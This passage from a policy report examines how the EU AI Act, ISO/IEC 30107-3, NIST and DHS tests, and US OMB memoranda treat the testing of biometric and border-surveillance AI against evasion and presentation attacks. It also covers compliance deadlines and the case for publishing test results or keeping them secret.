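An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission has published examples to help companies and authorities apply it. The table draws on two of the Commission's pages, *Migration, asylum and border control management* and *Biometrics*.

| Use | Treatment in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Searching stored camera footage for a suspect's face | High-risk |
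| Live face recognition for identity checks at a border crossing | High-risk |
| Towers that detect people near a border and alert patrols | High-risk |
| Detecting people at sea solely to rescue them | Outside the border category |
| Detecting morphs while deciding on a visa or asylum claim | High-risk |
| Detecting morphs while verifying a travel document | Outside the border category's detection and identification heading |
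| Checking faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people | Outside remote identification |
| Following a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and outline | Outside remote identification |
| Thermal cameras that detect trespassers on railway tracks | Outside remote identification |

The classification depends on a system's purpose and the harm it might do, so it is a poor guide to who has a motive to evade the system. A banned football supporter has a motive to fool the stadium camera, but the Commission doesn't count that camera as remote identification because visitors step up to it. The same reasoning excludes one-to-one checks, such as those at a passport gate, from the biometric category, although morphed passport photographs are used to fool these gates. The border category excludes the verification of travel documents, and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion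 covers comparing a traveller's face with a passport.

Most of the software tried at the Paris Olympics would probably also fall outside Article 15, because it was built to detect events and had no biometric function. A program that detects people walking towards a border is high-risk, while one that detects people entering a closed area at a rowing venue appears not to be. These examples are only guidance, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

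The Act has separately banned live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with some exceptions. Police may use it only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. The Act does not apply in Britain, but London's watchlists, which have included a man wanted for breach of bail, would be unlikely to qualify under it.

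### Exemptions and later dates

The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption survived the 2026 revision. A European army could therefore build a barrier like the one around Gaza without complying with Article 15. The exemption does not cover a camera network that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police, because the network is also used for policing.

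The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, policing and borders |
| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
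| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of large EU databases that were in service before 2 August 2027 |

The last row comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The databases include the Schengen police database, Eurodac and the Entry/Exit System, so the systems that check the most travellers have the longest to comply. Until the deadline, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account whenever it evaluates these systems.

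Older systems outside those databases need not comply unless their design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline. The relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a company that sells one camera system in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones afterwards without certification.

This arrangement could discourage security improvements. Companies usually respond to a newly discovered attack by retraining the model or adding a detector. If regulators treated that as a significant change, the improved version would have to meet every high-risk requirement, while the vulnerable one could stay on sale. The Commission could prevent this by stating that security fixes do not count as significant changes.

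### Standards still in preparation

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them officially. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The others are still in development.

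The draft standard that matters most for evasion is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), written to support the fifth paragraph of Article 15. It has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing the tests, deciding what to assume the attacker knows, and setting the pass criteria. The assumption about what the attacker knows could decide whether a system passes, as the gap between white-box and black-box attacks in the boat study showed. Its catalogue entry lists publication for January 2027, which would leave companies less than eleven months to use the standard before the duty begins.

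Even then, many makers, including those of border towers, will assess their own products. The Act provides for outside assessment of biometric systems, but a company that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to assess its own. A product that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration covers them. An authority buying cameras should check whether that declaration covers deceptive images or only software flaws and network attacks.

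### How testers measure presentation attacks

Biometric products already have a testing standard of their own. ISO/IEC (2023), in the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, set out how to test and report on software that detects presentation attacks. It uses two error rates, and the standard's word for an honest user's attempt is "bona fide":

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine.
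- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the detector flags as attacks.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts with each of three types of false face, and the detector accepts one of the first type, two of the second and 27 of the third. The APCERs are 1%, 2% and 27%. If the detector also flags ten of 500 honest users, the BPCER is 2%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the product stops 90% of attacks, because it accepted only 30 of 300, but an attacker who knew about the third type would succeed more than a quarter of the time.

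The standard's introduction compares two systems that each face ten types of attack. One detects 90% of attempts overall but always misses the tenth type, while the other detects 85% of every type. The second has a lower average but is safer against anyone who can find out about the tenth type. If the owner can keep attackers from using that type, the first is better.

Unlike these tests, ordinary accuracy tests use people who cooperate. ISO/IEC warns that significant uncooperative behaviour would make the usual error rates almost useless, and the low false match rates quoted for passport gates have the same limitation. The standard has separate measures for people who want to avoid a match, whom it calls concealers. One of these, listed among the abbreviations on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site on product standards, is the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate. This is the share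 of a concealer's attempts in which the system fails to pick the person out of its list. Police in London and Western Australia have published nothing equivalent for covered faces.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 also excludes attacks made away from the sensor and the security of the whole system. A certificate under this standard is therefore no evidence that a system can detect a photograph altered before it reached the passport office, for which there is a separate measure of morph resistance, or cope with the destruction of a camera. The "levels" that some advertisements and tenders mention are not part of the standard. They belong to the testing programme of one laboratory, iBeta, according to *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a glossary entry by the vendor VU Security.

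### What United States government tests found

NIST published its first large test of such software in September 2023, covering 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of attack. All the algorithms worked from ordinary images, without special sensors. Some developers' algorithms could detect two or three types of attack, but none could detect all nine. When the testers combined four of the best algorithms for spotting impostors, the combination did better than any of the four alone. This supports RAND's advice to combine detectors, at least where the detectors make different mistakes.

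The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products in more realistic settings. In 2023 its science directorate began a demonstration of remote identity checks, the kind that the New Jersey fraudster got past. The directorate tested document checks, selfie matching and attack detection separately, and performance varied widely between products. A 2020 DHS test with masked volunteers had also found a wide gap between typical and best performers.

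Both sets of results concern specific product versions, most of which will have changed by now. They still show buyers that the name of a technology predicts very little about how well a product works. Two suppliers can both truthfully offer "presentation attack detection" even if one product stops most of the attacks in a test and the other stops few.

### What American agencies must ask for

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15, so the main obligations fall on the agencies that use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them in two memoranda in April 2025. One, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had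 until April 2026 to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The rules exempt national security systems, as Europe's do.

The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and requires agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system after they buy it. This matters because a supplier may update a model every few months. An agency that cannot inspect the model must test it another way, such as by submitting its own inputs and examining the results. Neither memorandum sets a maximum miss rate for people trying to evade detection, and an agency could complete the required tests using only people who behave normally. CBP has bought hundreds of border towers without establishing what share of people they detect.

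Marcus Comiter's 2019 Belfer Center report, which predates both the European and the American rules, proposed more demanding "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that companies must follow to handle card payments. Regulators would make them mandatory for government and other high-risk uses. Before adopting AI, an organisation would test the system's suitability by weighing how easily someone could attack it, what damage would follow, and whether a method without AI would do. The organisation would also plan its response to attacks and work out which other systems would be exposed if one were compromised.

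The suitability question may be the most useful part of the proposal, but Article 15 does not require it. A border agency that asked this question might conclude that a tower needs patrols behind it. Mapping shared weaknesses would also have been relevant in France, where the Paris police and both transport operators used the same program. The payment card comparison also has an unfavourable side. Customers' complaints about fraud give card companies a running check on whether compliance works, but police have no such check because people don't complain when a camera fails to recognise them.

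### Publishing test results or keeping them secret

Buyers need published test results to compare products, because suppliers have a reason to choose flattering tests. Courts need them because a defendant arrested after a face match can't properly challenge the evidence without knowing how often the software errs on pictures of that quality. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes, as in the French evaluation, when committee members questioned the operators' counts.

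The argument for secrecy is that detailed test results can help an attacker choose a method the system misses. In ISO/IEC's example, a system detects nine of ten attack types, and publishing the name of the tenth would cut the detection rate from 90% to 0% for anyone who used it. A camera owner may be unable to fix the weakness for months. Secrecy may also deter people who would take the risk if they knew that the system often missed attacks.

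The value of secrecy depends on what is kept secret. RAND's experiment suggested that hiding a model's design and data gives it little protection, and evaders who cover their faces need no information about the model. A wanted person who reads that a system has a hit rate of 89% learns that the cameras sometimes miss people, which most would guess anyway, but not how to avoid detection. However, an authority has good reason to withhold details of an attack that works every time until the supplier has fixed the product.

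A tester can publish a system's error rates without releasing the test material. NIST publishes error rates for each algorithm by name but keeps the test images private, so developers cannot tune their software to them and attackers cannot copy them. The National Physical Laboratory also published hit rates for a live police system at several thresholds, with no sign that this harmed the police. Such harm would be hard to detect, though, because a wanted person who made use of a published result would rarely be identified.

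The AI Act requires companies to register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. This protects operational details, but it leaves the public knowing least about the systems with the most power over individuals. A better rule would require publishing a system's overall miss and false alarm rates, the test conditions and the number of people tested. Results for specific attacks would go only to buyers, regulators and, under a judge's control, the defence.

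### Whether a certificate predicts performance against new attacks

The introduction to the ISO/IEC standard states that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to apply to another. For fingerprints alone, variations in materials, age, moisture and manufacture produce tens of thousands of possible types of attack instrument. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would still not apply to a new material.

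A perfect score leaves some uncertainty even about the attacks that the laboratory tested. If a detector stops all 150 attempts of one type, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Ten attempts with each of 15 masks provide less information, because a flaw in one mask affects all ten.

The case results are consistent with this. A person detector hardened against adversarial patterns still failed against a newly designed one, and a program for spotting altered fingerprints did much worse on a second agency's prints. In both cases the test material had changed and the software had not become worse. Nobody had changed the fingerprint material on purpose.

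A certificate is still useful because most evaders seem to use simple methods that laboratories already know. A buyer can reasonably reject a product that fails on known attacks, because it will also fail against attackers who make little effort. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, and it becomes weaker still as the target becomes more valuable to a patient attacker, such as an organised passport-selling group.

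Testers can estimate how well a system handles new attacks by withholding some attack types from its developer. For example, they might let the developer prepare for seven types and then test the system on three others. If it misses 3% of attacks of the seven types and 40% of the other three, the 40% is the better guide to next year's attacks, though it is still an estimate limited by what the testers could imagine. Red teams, groups that try to defeat a system by any method they choose, come closer to a real adversary, but their results depend on their skill and time and are difficult to compare between products.

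The date and version on a certificate matter as much as the score. A retrained model is in effect a new product, and changing the alert threshold can invalidate a good result even if the model stays the same. The draft European cybersecurity standard has one clause on which events call for new testing and another on red-team tests. An assessment under Article 15 may describe the system the company sold and not the one in use, depending largely on how strictly the final version defines those events.
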